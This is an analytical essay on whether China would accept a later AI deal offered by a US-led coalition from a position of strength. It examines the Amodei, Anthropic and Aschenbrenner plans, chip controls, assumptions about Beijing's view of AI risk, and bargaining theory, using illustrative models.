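# Would China accept an AI deal offered from strength? The assumptions behind racing first and negotiating later

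## What do entente strategies expect China to agree to?

An entente strategy is a plan in which a coalition of democracies gains a lead in powerful AI and uses it to set terms for rivals, especially China. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, popularized the name in an October 2024 essay, taking it from a then-unpublished paper by the research institute RAND. The physicist Max Tegmark attacked the idea under the same name in *The Hopium Wars*.

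Some versions of the plan end in a bargain with China, the "later deal". Once their lead is clear, the democracies offer China a share of AI's benefits, and in return China stops competing at the frontier. Whether China would accept depends first on what the offer contains. Advocates of a lead did not all have the same offer in mind, and some had hardly any.

### Who leads, and by how much

Frontier AI means systems about as capable as the best in existence, and frontier development means building such systems or better ones. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one index and uses it to measure how many months Chinese models trail American ones. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the top of the index was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

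Estimates for 2026 vary around that figure. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), rated V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. CAISI also concluded that the gap was widening. The technology news site The Decoder was sceptical, because CAISI probably has its own political agenda and an independent index from Artificial Analysis shows the gap holding steady. Anyone can download open-weight models, many of which come from China. The best of them have been about four months behind the best closed models since January 2026, according to Epoch AI.

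In July the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models on one kind of coding test. Axios' headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) was premature. According to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index that month but fell to ninth by September because American companies had released better models. K3 also did worse on harder and more dangerous work. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged between 28 and 29.

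Two later figures for the gap between American and Chinese AI could both be right, though they seem to conflict. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 percent, the smallest on record. Seven weeks later, Ahmed (2026) warned of a gap of up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Scores tend to bunch together near the top of a test, so a few points can stand for many months of work. An American lead of between four and nine months seems a fair summary for late 2026.

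### Why chips matter

The usual explanation for the lead is compute, the supply of advanced chips that companies use to train AI models and run them for customers. American firms such as Nvidia design the best chips, and manufacturers and toolmakers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands provide much of the rest of the supply chain. The United States introduced export controls aimed at Chinese AI in October 2022 (Fortune, 2026). The controls restrict sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them.

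The fullest argument that the controls work is in Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that sets out one good and one bad scenario for 2028. Anthropic cites an analysis in which China's Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, and an estimate that tighter controls would leave America with about 11 times the compute of China's AI sector. Anthropic attributes the small gap between American and Chinese models, despite the large gap in chips, to leaks. Smugglers bring chips into China, and Chinese companies use restricted chips in data centres in Southeast Asia, which is legal because American law covers the sale of a chip but not its remote use. Chinese labs also train their models on the answers of stronger ones, a practice called distillation.

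Anthropic sells frontier models and would gain from a crackdown on Chinese competitors, so its account deserves some caution. But Chinese executives have themselves complained of a chip shortage. The best counterevidence comes from Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company, which claims to have trained a very large model on Chinese processors alone. Fortune reported in July that the model performed about as well as the models OpenAI and Anthropic had released in February. If Meituan's claim is right, the controls slow China down but don't shut it out.

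People who talk of a race to frontier AI often see the finish line as superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, is one of the best-known statements of this view. He argues that superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years could then be as decisive as the technology that let an American-led coalition destroy the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war in 1991.

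Anthropic rejects the word "race" because it expects a continuing contest that nobody conclusively wins. Kyle Chan went further, telling a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at artificial general intelligence at all, and want to spread AI through manufacturing, health care and government services. This disagreement matters for any deal because a country that agrees to drop out gives up its whole future position if there is a finish line, but something valuable and more ordinary if there isn't.

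### The steps before the offer

The plans follow roughly the same order: secure the lead, deny chips to the rival, build a coalition, and only then offer the rival terms.

Entente strategies differ on how large the lead must be. Aschenbrenner wants about two years. With only two months, he argues, the United States would have no margin for safety and would have to rush through the most dangerous stage of development, whereas a healthy lead would let it pause, perhaps for six months, to make sure its systems are safe. Anthropic wants 12 to 24 months by 2028. Dario Amodei gives no number in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, asking only for "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one)". He also wants a lead for safety reasons. In an interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, he argued that democracies without one would face a racing dynamic that makes it hard to guard against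 the dangers of their own AI, though he conceded that trying to both secure a lead and guard against those dangers might be futile. The actual gap at the end of 2026 is well short of both Aschenbrenner's two years and Anthropic's minimum of 12 months, so on either plan it is too early to make China an offer.

Amodei and Anthropic rely heavily on denying China chips. Amodei's coalition would block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and the equipment for making them, and Anthropic would close the leaks described above. Aschenbrenner welcomes the controls but doubts that they are enough. He thinks China can make adequate chips at home, and points out that in a decade it built about as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He worries more that China will steal the key methods or the finished models. The lead he wants therefore depends at least as much on securing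 American laboratories as on keeping chips from Chinese ones.

Amodei's 2024 proposal puts the most emphasis on the coalition, which would use what he called the carrot and the stick. The stick is "robust military superiority" built with AI. The carrot is a share of AI's benefits, which the coalition would offer to "a wider and wider group of countries". He compares this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. The adversary would come last, after so many other countries had accepted that it was nearly alone.

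Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, added detail to the design. Coalition members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely among themselves, deny both to outsiders and defend each other against hostile AI. Anthropic's coalition looks more like a customer base, in which countries adopt American AI because it is the best and Chinese companies lose their markets outside a small group of autocracies. Aschenbrenner describes a US-led alliance of democracies but gives little detail.

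### The terms

| Plan | What China would do | What China would get | If China refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Accept a regime of nonproliferation and safety norms | A guarantee of non-interference in its affairs, and the peaceful benefits of superintelligence | The United States uses its lead to enforce safety norms |
| Amodei, October 2024 | "Give up competing with democracies" | "All the benefits", and no fight with "a superior foe" | Isolation, facing a stronger military coalition |
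| Anthropic, May 2026 | Cooperate on AI governance, strategic competition and trade | No stated offer | The American lead goes on growing |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Meet the coalition's standards, which rule out AI-powered repression | Membership, with chips, shared benefits and mutual defence | The coalition tries to "contain and outcompete" it |

Aschenbrenner is the most definite about timing. In his account, the United States makes the offer once it is clear that it will decisively win, and China negotiates because it knows this too. He considers an earlier treaty fanciful because either side could too easily attempt a breakout, a secret or sudden return to forbidden development in order to overtake the other. He also thinks a generous offer serves American interests, because a China with nothing to hope for might try sabotage or a last-ditch attack.

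Aschenbrenner is much less definite about what China has to stop doing. In nuclear diplomacy, "nonproliferation" separates the states that hold a weapon from the states that agree not to acquire it, and he does not say which group China would be in. The natural reading is that China would go without superintelligence, since the offer comes after an American victory and the regime is meant to keep the technology from spreading. That would be a large undertaking, because Beijing would have to hold back every Chinese company working at the frontier. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American frontier companies with a changing group of dozens in China.

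Aschenbrenner's offer in return is also large. His deal leaves the Chinese Communist Party in charge of China and promises not to interfere, even though he warns elsewhere in the same chapter that superintelligence could make a dictator's rule permanent and lists the party's crimes at some length.

Amodei's 2024 offer is less specific. The passage refers to "our worst adversaries" without naming a country, but there is little doubt that he means China, which he describes three paragraphs earlier as the state that free trade failed to liberalise. He also doesn't define "competing". It could mean frontier development, but nothing in the sentence limits it to AI, and read literally, it includes military rivalry and the contest for influence abroad. Giving those up would be a considerably larger concession than halting one kind of research.

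Amodei wants the adversary to take "the same bargain as the rest of the world", and the rest of the world gets its benefits "in exchange for supporting the coalition's strategy to promote democracy". Read strictly, this means the Chinese Communist Party would be agreeing to promote the system that would remove it from power. A looser reading, in which China would only have to stand aside, is probably fairer to Amodei.

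But even the looser version includes no promise to leave the Party alone. Amodei hopes that democracies will use their better AI to open channels of information that autocracies cannot block, and that uncensored AI will give people tools for undermining repressive governments. He calls the best outcome an "eternal 1991", meaning a world where democracies keep the upper hand. 1991 was also the year the Soviet Union ceased to exist. Aschenbrenner takes nearly the opposite approach and would promise to leave the Party alone in exchange for China's restraint, whereas Amodei would offer benefits such as medicine and economic growth and hope that the government gradually gives way.

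By June 2026 Amodei had changed the form of the offer. Every member would keep "full authority over its own affairs", and states that are not natural allies could join if they met the standards. The coalition would require such a state to change its conduct at home, above all by not using AI to tyrannize its own people. A China that qualified would receive chips, and nothing in the plan would stop it from using them to develop frontier AI. Amodei allows that some states may never qualify, in which case the coalition would keep working against them.

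The 2028 paper contains the least in the way of an offer to China. In Anthropic's good scenario, the United States gains "significant leverage with which to incentivize cooperation from Beijing", but the paper does not specify the incentives. Anthropic also does not ask China to stop developing AI. In the same scenario, Chinese developers continue and reach the American level of 2028 in 2029 or 2030. Anthropic supports holding AI safety talks with Chinese experts before the United States has a large lead, but expects them to go best once it does.

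So only Aschenbrenner's plan is strictly a later deal, with a clear moment for the offer, stated benefits and an end to China's bid for the frontier, though that last term is partly inferred. Amodei's 2024 bargain is similar in substance, but China would have to concede more and would be guaranteed less. The June 2026 coalition has conditions of entry rather than a later deal, and the 2028 paper describes a strong bargaining position but no bargain. Amodei and Anthropic, the company he runs, may have left out a settlement with Beijing only because they thought it didn't belong in papers aimed at American policymakers, not because they had given up on one.

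In the two plans that do contain a bargain, the case for racing assumes that the Communist Party would use powerful AI to dominate its neighbours and make its own rule permanent. The later deal would require the same party to leave the frontier to its rivals in return for a share of the benefits and, at best, a promise of non-interference. It is unclear why a party with those aims would accept these terms.

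## What do the authors assume about how Beijing sees AI risk?

China's leaders might accept terms like these if they expected advanced AI to cause mass death or escape human control, because they would then have something to gain from restraint, even if it left a rival ahead. But some critics of the race say its supporters believe that Beijing gives little or no weight to catastrophic AI risk (the indifference assumption).

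In an August 2025 op-ed for Time, *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, Brian Tse summed up the attitude of American policy and tech circles in general as "China doesn't care about AI safety—so why should we?" Tse runs Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety.

It matters who really reasons this way, because people who say that China won't stop can mean at least four different things:

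- Indifference: China's leaders don't take catastrophic risk seriously, so they will build whatever they can.
- Rivalry: they may take the risk seriously, but they are more afraid of falling behind the United States.
- Distrust: they might even prefer restraint, but neither side could rely on the other to keep an agreement.
- Regime: China must not lead because the Communist Party would use powerful AI to repress and dominate people, whatever it thinks about the risk.

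Different evidence would count against each of these four arguments. A sincere speech by Xi Jinping about losing control of AI would greatly weaken the argument that Beijing is indifferent to AI risk, but it would have little effect on the other three. China could answer the rivalry argument only by giving up something valuable for the sake of safety. The distrust argument depends less on what anyone believes than on whether each side can check what the other is doing. Only a different kind of government in Beijing would refute the regime argument.

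### Aschenbrenner's "fanciful" treaty

Aschenbrenner thinks very badly of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). He dismisses the hope of an international safety treaty as "fanciful", but his reason is not that Beijing wouldn't care about AI risk.

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner imagines a world in which the American and Chinese governments are both "AGI-pilled enough to take safety risk seriously". Someone who is AGI-pilled believes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as a person, is coming soon and will change nearly everything. Aschenbrenner argues that both governments in that world also realise that economic and military dominance is at stake, and that a country a few months behind might never catch up.

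So he grants, at least for the sake of argument, that Beijing would take the risk seriously, contrary to the indifference assumption, and concludes that the treaty would probably fail anyway. This is a strong form of the rivalry argument. On this view, the enormous power of superintelligence would make governments both fear it and want to have it first, so convincing Beijing of the danger could make it race harder.

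He then adds distrust, since each side would fear a breakout by the other. He asks how the climate treaties have gone, and considers climate a dramatically easier problem. Most governments accept that climate change is dangerous, but cutting emissions is costly and each country would like the others to do it, so he probably doesn't have indifference in mind.

Aschenbrenner claims that governments that grasp the danger of superintelligence will also grasp its strategic value, but he doesn't claim the reverse. Chinese leaders could come to see superintelligence as the decisive weapon and still treat loss of control as a technical detail for engineers to handle. His argument doesn't depend on China being indifferent to the danger, but it doesn't rule that out.

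He mostly describes the China of 2024 as not yet having noticed AGI. He writes about what will happen "if and when the CCP wakes up to AGI", which suggests that he doesn't think the Party has already weighed the risk and dismissed it. He allows that the leadership might decide that AI threatens the Party and stifle it with regulation, though he "wouldn't count on it". That would be fear for the Party's own power, which is not quite the same as fear of a catastrophe. He also raises the possibility, without predicting it, that China could overtake the United States by being less cautious.

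He concludes that the United States should assume, for planning purposes, that China will make an all-out effort to build AGI, but he also writes, "I genuinely do not know the intentions of the CCP".

### Amodei and Anthropic

In one remark, Amodei came closer to assuming that Beijing is indifferent to AI risk. In his 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he mentioned American efforts to send a delegation to discuss AI safety with China. His understanding was that "there wasn't that much interest from the Chinese side". He said he hoped this would change, and noted that he had not been there himself.

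Julian Gewirtz, who worked on the issue in the Biden administration, gave a similar account in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* in May 2026. He said that Beijing at first gave the Americans "the cold shoulder" when they tried to put AI safety on the agenda for a meeting between the two presidents, then gradually realised that including it had no major downside. Neither response reveals much about what Chinese leaders fear. They might have been worried about AI but unwilling to discuss it with a rival that had just cut off their supply of chips, and they might have agreed later only because they saw no harm in talking.

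Most of what Amodei said in the interview applied equally to both countries. A single law can bind every AI company in the United States, but the United States and China have no authority above them, a condition he called "Hobbesian international anarchy". He argued that AI has so much economic and military value that it would be rational for both to keep developing it. The arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe worried him, but he thought they were "not anywhere near strong enough" to persuade two competing superpowers to pause.

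If this is indifference, Washington shares it. Amodei also thought it could end, because a convincing demonstration that AI endangered civilisation might "change the game". He told safety researchers who want a pause that their first task should be to produce that evidence, which suggests he thought Chinese leaders could be persuaded. He expected less from treaties, which he said might make things 10% safer, and he showed a fairly mild distrust of China by noting that it had not always kept its climate commitments.

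Amodei was gloomier by January 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he expected authoritarian countries to "simply keep going" if every company in the democracies stopped or slowed down, because the technology was so valuable and there was no meaningful way to enforce an agreement. He was again arguing from rivalry and distrust. China might also keep going because it was indifferent to the risk, and the passage doesn't rule that out, but he doesn't offer that explanation. He saw the same weakness at home, complaining that American policymakers had largely rejected even chip controls and modest regulation because there was so much money to be made.

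An exception in the same essay is the best evidence that Amodei does not hold the indifference assumption. He says he is generally sceptical of international cooperation on AI, but thinks there is some chance of global restraint on AI that helps people make biological weapons. He writes, "Even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks." An AI-assisted plague is a catastrophic AI risk on almost any definition, and Amodei assumes here that Beijing would want to prevent one.

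Amodei doesn't explain why dictatorships would accept restraint on bioweapons but not on frontier development. The likely reason is that restraint on bioweapons would require them to give up much less. Anthropic runs filters that detect and block requests for help with biological weapons, which add close to 5% to the cost of answering users for some models. A country that required such filters would lose very little power, while halting frontier development might cause it to lose its independence, if he is right about the stakes. Chinese leaders could therefore fear both dangers equally and still agree to act on only one of them.

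Anthropic's 2028 paper also doesn't seem to assume that Beijing is indifferent to AI risk. It acknowledges that "increasing numbers of researchers in China's AI labs and policy community" worry about safety, but complains that Chinese companies' safety practices still lag behind American ones. It blames close competition for pushing both American and Chinese companies to release models before testing them properly. It also lists preparing for shared dangers among the two countries' common interests. But the paper says little about what China's top leadership thinks of the risk, so one could still blame the gap in safety practices on indifference among those leaders.

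Anthropic and Amodei want to stay ahead mainly because of China's regime. Amodei told ChinaTalk that if China had liberalised, his view "would be completely different". Others make the same case without discussing Beijing's view of catastrophic risk. In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) warned a Senate committee that authoritarian governments could use AI to track and coerce individuals on a scale that earlier tyrants only dreamed of. If that is the worry, a Chinese lead would be just as unwelcome however careful Beijing was about safety.

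### Who says that China doesn't care?

It was once a reasonable guess that Beijing was indifferent to AI risk. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, reports that some of China's most influential scientists were thinking about catastrophic risks from AI early on, but that it was unclear whether their concerns reached the government. Senior officials said for years that AI must be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", but in context they seemed to mean national security and state control. Chinese uses one word for both "safety" and "security", which makes their meaning harder to judge, as Chang pointed out in a statement to American senators. The first hint that worries about frontier AI were entering policy came in September 2021, in ethical norms from an expert committee of the science ministry.

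In June 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that China's leaders had signalled concern about AI safety, but that their immediate aim was to promote innovation and economic growth. It thought the motivation to deal with catastrophic risks might be limited in China, "as elsewhere". This resembles the rivalry argument, except that growth outweighs safety concerns at least as much as competition with America does.

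Many remarks by American executives and officials make China sound indifferent to AI risk, but most of them are predictions about its behaviour. Mateusz studied the case for racing at the research group Convergence Analysis and found that its advocates commonly claim China would race whatever the United States did. He quotes Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who said in 2021 that "China is not busy stopping things because of regulation". He also quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI, who warned the Senate in May 2023 that regulation could slow American industry and let China or somebody else move faster. Neither remark addresses whether Chinese leaders fear AI.

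Among senior officials, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, probably came nearest to stating an assumption about how Beijing sees AI risk. In January 2025 he defended Trump's decision to revoke President Biden's executive order on AI, which he said had hamstrung American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". This implies that China would not, but a government can refuse to copy American rules for many reasons, including the belief that its own are better. A year later, *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’* (Bove, 2026) reported Sacks's worry that the United States could lose through its own pessimism, which is a separate matter from what Beijing believes.

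Another group of statements treats China itself as the danger and American leadership as safety, so the people making them don't need a theory about what the Chinese government fears. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* collects several. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote that the greatest risk of AI is that China wins global dominance and the West does not. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent posted in spring 2026 that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any country but the United States set the global standard.

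Bessent seems to assume that Beijing also wants to keep AI away from terrorists and criminals. After Trump's visit to China in May 2026, Bessent told CNBC that the two governments would discuss how to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors", according to Semafor. He could believe Beijing shares this concern and still want America to win the AI race. Amodei makes a similar assumption about bioweapons.

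Policy analysts most often object to a deal because they distrust Beijing. Before the same summit, McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, predicted in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing "will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety". This comes close to assuming that Beijing is indifferent to the risk, because a government that really feared a catastrophe would have some reason to negotiate honestly. But McGuire also recommended narrow talks combined with maximum pressure through export controls to "shift Beijing's calculus", so he must think that Beijing weighs its interests and could change its position.

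Some AI safety campaigners are wary too. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) reports that Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said Washington must talk to China "from a position of strength" because the CCP is an adversary. In September the columnist Thorbecke (2026) wrote in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that the "prevailing assumption" is that cooperation with Beijing on frontier risks is impossible. That description seems right, and the assumption is much broader than a belief that Beijing is indifferent to the risks, since someone could reach it from any of the first three reasons on the list.

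The best evidence that people hold the indifference assumption comes from private conversations. In Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, a podcast episode with Tse, the host described policy discussions at The Curve, a conference in Berkeley. Many of them, including some with technical staff at frontier AI companies, started from the premise that China would never slow down, and some from the premise that "China doesn't care about AI safety". This is stronger evidence than Tse's general complaint about American circles because the host took part in the discussions. But the host didn't name the speakers, and indifference was apparently the less common premise.

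"China won't stop" is easy to confuse with "China doesn't care", and both sides of the debate probably do so. A lobbyist who wants to block a regulation has no reason to spell out which one he means, and a critic who hears the first may report the second. Tse's slogan fits the people at the conference who said it, and perhaps Sacks on an ungenerous reading, but it is mostly wrong as a description of the published case for racing.

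Not all critics make this charge. The main complaint in Transformer is that Americans wrongly believe China is racing for AGI, which concerns China's ambitions rather than its fears. Tegmark expects China to copy an entente strategy and both sides to cut corners on safety, in what he calls a "suicide race". The magazine Current Affairs mocks Amodei for dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, a hostile but recognisable version of the regime argument.

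The assumption that Beijing is indifferent to AI risk therefore seems to be a fairly common slogan but is rarely stated as a premise. Aschenbrenner and Amodei, who did most to popularise the idea of winning first and bargaining afterwards, do not rely on it. Both leave open how much China's leaders fear a catastrophe, because they think that in a close race even great fear would probably not make those leaders stop.

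## Does expecting a deal contradict those assumptions?

Anyone who does hold the indifference assumption, and also expects a later deal, faces an obvious objection. They seem to think that China will ignore the dangers of AI now and accept limits on its AI later. As numbered premises, the position looks like this:

1. China's leaders give little or no weight to catastrophic AI risk.
2. Because of this, they will not restrain their AI development by agreement, so the United States has to race.
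3. Once they have clearly fallen behind, they will agree to restrain their AI development.

The second and third premises can both hold because they concern different times. One is about an offer today, with China perhaps four to nine months behind, and the other is about an offer after the gap has grown. China could sensibly refuse the first offer and accept the second if something relevant changed in between. The objector replies that nothing relevant will have changed. On this view, China refuses because it is indifferent to the risk, and a bigger American lead would not make it care more, so we should expect it to keep refusing.

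That reply needs a further premise, which people rarely state:

4. A government will restrain its AI development only if it fears what AI could do.

If this is true, expecting a deal does contradict those assumptions, because an indifferent China would never agree, however large the American lead. If it is false, an indifferent China would lack one motive for restraint but still have the others.

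But if supporters of racing give up the fourth premise, they accept that China could agree to limits without fearing AI. They then can't show that China would refuse a deal today just by saying that it doesn't care about AI safety. They would also have to explain why its other motives couldn't yet lead it to accept one.

The fourth premise probably comes naturally to people who work on AI safety, because fear of a catastrophe is their own reason for wanting to slow down. But people also accept limits for reasons other than fear of catastrophe. A baker who sells her shop may promise the buyer not to open another one on the same street because she wants the money. If the buyer is a large chain, she may also expect to lose if she competes with it.

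China could have both of the baker's motives, gain and fear of defeat, which are Amodei's carrot and stick. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests an offer based on gain, in which the American government would share specialised AI models that favour defence over attack, and rival states would credibly commit to stop certain high-risk work. Aschenbrenner relies more on fear of defeat. He thinks the prospect of losing would leave China with no better option than a deal.

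China's leaders might also be indifferent to the risk now but frightened by the time the offer comes, perhaps because of a serious accident. Someone who believes the fourth premise could then expect a later deal without contradiction. But the American lead would matter much less, because the accident would have persuaded them to negotiate, and they might have done so even if China were not so far behind.

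The objection therefore mostly fails to show a logical contradiction. It is still a good challenge, because anyone who expects a later deal has to explain which motive would replace fear and why it would be strong enough.

### A simple model of China's choice

Some rough arithmetic makes it easier to see how strong the other motives need to be. The following model is only an illustration with invented numbers, and none of the plans contains anything like it. Suppose China's leaders compare what they expect from accepting the later deal with what they expect from refusing it. They accept if:

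c·b − (1 − c)·S > q·V − K − r·D

The left side is the value of accepting:

- b is the benefit that the United States promises.
- c is the chance that it delivers.
- S is China's loss if it doesn't deliver, after China has given up the frontier.

The right side is the value of refusing:

- q is China's chance of catching up.
- V is what catching up would be worth.
- K is the cost of the pressure that the United States puts on a China that refuses.
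- r is the risk of catastrophe that China would remove by stopping its own development.
- D is the loss in a catastrophe. For an indifferent China, r·D counts as zero.

Let b = 40, S = 60, V = 100, K = 10 and D = 500. The promised benefits are then worth less than half as much to China as catching up, and China loses more from a broken promise than it gains from a kept one.

| Situation | c | q | r | Accepting | Refusing | China's choice |
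|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fear, far behind, fairly trusting | 0.8 | 0.2 | – | 20 | 10 | Accepts |
| No fear, even chance of catching up | 0.8 | 0.5 | – | 20 | 40 | Refuses |
| No fear, far behind, doubts the promise | 0.5 | 0.2 | – | −10 | 10 | Refuses |
| Fear, and stopping removes much of the risk | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 20 | −20 | Accepts |
| Fear, but America's racing leaves most of the risk | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 20 | 30 | Refuses |

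In the top row, China has an 80% chance of gaining 40 and a 20% chance of losing 60, so it expects 20 from the deal. If it refuses, it has a 20% chance of winning 100 but loses 10 from the pressure, so it expects 10. China accepts even though it has no fear of AI, so a deal doesn't require fear.

The agreement is fragile, though. With the rest of that row unchanged, China refuses once its chance of catching up reaches 30%, or once its trust in the offer falls to 70%. Even if China were certain that the United States would deliver, it would refuse with an even chance of catching up. A country only months behind may well rate its chances that highly, which would be a reason to postpone the offer, as the plans do.

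With these values, an indifferent China accepts only if its trust in the American promise (c) exceeds its hope of catching up (q) by more than 50 percentage points. The United States can try to lower that hope by extending its lead, but this could also lower China's trust, because a stronger America would find it easier to break its word.

Suppose that racing cuts China's chance of catching up from 0.5 to 0.2, but also cuts its trust in the offer from 0.8 to 0.5. Before the race, accepting is worth 20 to China and refusing is worth 40. Afterwards, accepting is worth −10 and refusing is worth 10. Both values fall by 30, so China still prefers refusing by 20. A small enough loss of trust would have left room for a deal, so a lead helps only if it reduces China's chance of catching up more than it reduces China's trust.

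Pressure may have a similar double effect. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that tighter chip controls will undermine the cooperation on AI safety that Anthropic says it wants. He allows that the controls might still be worthwhile, but wants their supporters to acknowledge this drawback. In the model, chip controls raise K and probably lower q. Both changes make China more likely to accept, but the controls could also lower c.

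The model leaves out a lot. It treats China's leaders as one person who can put a number on everything, and it assumes that they would keep a deal after accepting it. Nobody knows the real values. The model is most useful for showing which beliefs a supporter of the later deal has to defend.

### Would a frightened China stop alone?

In the last two rows of the table, China fears a catastrophe equally, with D at 500, but its stopping reduces the risk by different amounts. With a reduction of 12 percentage points, China accepts easily. With a reduction of two points, because the United States keeps racing and creates most of the danger, China refuses. The break-even point is a reduction of four percentage points.

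Fear is therefore not enough for a one-sided deal, in which China stops and the United States carries on. A Chinese leader who believes that any superintelligence could escape human control would not feel much safer after closing only the Chinese laboratories. Mateusz quotes Tegmark's description of a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either one crosses the finish line, so China would lose even if it dropped out and only America finished.

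A China that fears AI would want limits on both countries. Suppose that, even after allowing for some American cheating, a mutual halt reduces the risk by 12 percentage points. With the other numbers unchanged, China would accept the halt even if it were offered no benefits (b = 0), because the deal would be worth −12 and refusing would be worth −20. To persuade the same China to stop alone, which would reduce the risk by only two points, the United States would have to raise its offer from 40 to more than 52.

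This creates a problem for people who hope that Beijing will come to fear AI before America makes its offer. Fear would make China more willing to accept limits, but it could also make China less satisfied with the limits on offer. A frightened China would think that only half of the danger, and perhaps the wrong half, was addressed by a later deal leaving America free to continue.

Supporters of an entente strategy can fairly reply that a one-sided deal may remove more risk than it seems to, because it ends the race as well as the Chinese programme. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both want a lead partly so that America has time to be careful. If haste is the main danger, a Chinese withdrawal would make American AI safer too. The risk could then fall by well over two percentage points, and a frightened China might reasonably stop even if America did not.

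For this to work, Beijing would have to believe that America would slow down once it had no serious foreign rival, even though American companies would still be racing each other. Amodei thinks regulation could handle that, but he is pessimistic about Washington's willingness to regulate, and it would be strange for Beijing to be more confident than he is.

Ding also doubts that a large American lead makes AI safer. In ChinAI, he cites a paper by Armstrong and colleagues on races between AI teams. In the paper's model, when teams keep their progress private, adding more teams increases the danger at low levels of capability but reduces it at higher levels. This isn't decisive, because the paper is theoretical and Ding himself thinks the question needs more research. But it is a reason not to assume that a China worried about safety would see an American monopoly as the safe outcome.

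### Why would China believe the promise?

In the model, the deal fails if China's trust in it is too low. Sincerity on the part of the United States may not be enough to prevent this, because a deal can fail even between two countries that understand each other's intentions perfectly.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asks why rational governments sometimes fail to reach a settlement, given that war is costly and there should almost always be one that both sides would prefer to fighting. He gives two main reasons. The first is that each side has private information about its strength and resolve, and a reason to bluff. The second is the commitment problem, in which a bargain would benefit both sides but at least one would have an incentive to break it later.

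Fearon also considered whether some prizes can't be divided, but found this explanation less convincing because countries can usually compensate each other with something else. Powell (2006) went further and argued that indivisible prizes are really commitment problems too. So even if only one country can be first in AI, the winner could in principle compensate the loser, but it would be difficult to make the loser believe that it will.

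The baker in the earlier example can go to court if the buyer stops paying her, but no court has the power to enforce agreements between countries. This matters most when the balance of power is about to shift.

Suppose two states share something worth 1 a year, and each discounts the future by 10% a year, so the whole stream is worth 10. If they fight, the winner takes everything from then on. The rising state would have a 50% chance of winning today and a 90% chance next year, and the declining state would lose 1 by fighting, whoever won. These numbers are invented too, but they fit Fearon's model. A permanent even split would be worth 5 to each state, which is better for both than war today.

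Next year, the rising state can demand the whole prize. The declining state would have a 10% chance of winning something worth 10, minus the 1 it would lose by fighting, so it would gain nothing by resisting. The most it can expect from peace is therefore this year's 1. If it fights today, it can expect half of 10, minus the 1 lost by fighting, which is 4. So it attacks, although both states would have preferred the even split.

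Fearon finds that the declining state attacks when δp₂ − p₁ > C(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of victory before and after the shift in power, C is the declining state's cost of war, and δ is how much it values next year compared with this one. A large enough shift makes war rational even when both sides know exactly how strong the other is.

Fearon stresses that the declining state doesn't have to expect an invasion. It fears "the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger. For China, that peace could mean that the United States never attacks but uses its overwhelming position to renegotiate every dispute, including how much of AI's benefits China receives.

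The later deal probably resembles another of Fearon's cases even more closely, the one in which countries bargain over something that is itself a source of power. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin apparently thought he needed in order to defend Leningrad. Finland refused, largely because it feared he would use them to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Frontier AI would be a far larger concession than a few tiny islands. By giving it up, China would weaken its position in every later negotiation, including any over whether the United States had kept its side of the deal.

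Fearon notes that this kind of war requires a concession that changes the balance of power in one large jump. If the two sides can trade in small enough steps, neither has to take a great risk. An AI deal could in principle work like this, with China slowing down a little and receiving a little each time. Such a deal would be easier to arrange if Anthropic is right that the competition has no finish line. If a lead of a few months can suddenly become decisive, as Aschenbrenner thinks possible, some step might be too big to take safely.

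Delaney applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*. He thinks a country that developed superintelligence alone would be more than 50% likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others. No other country could then punish it for breaking earlier agreements. He believes a guaranteed share of the resulting abundance would be very attractive compared with risking a nuclear war, so he sees guaranteeing that share as the main problem. In the model, b could be large and China might still refuse because c is too small.

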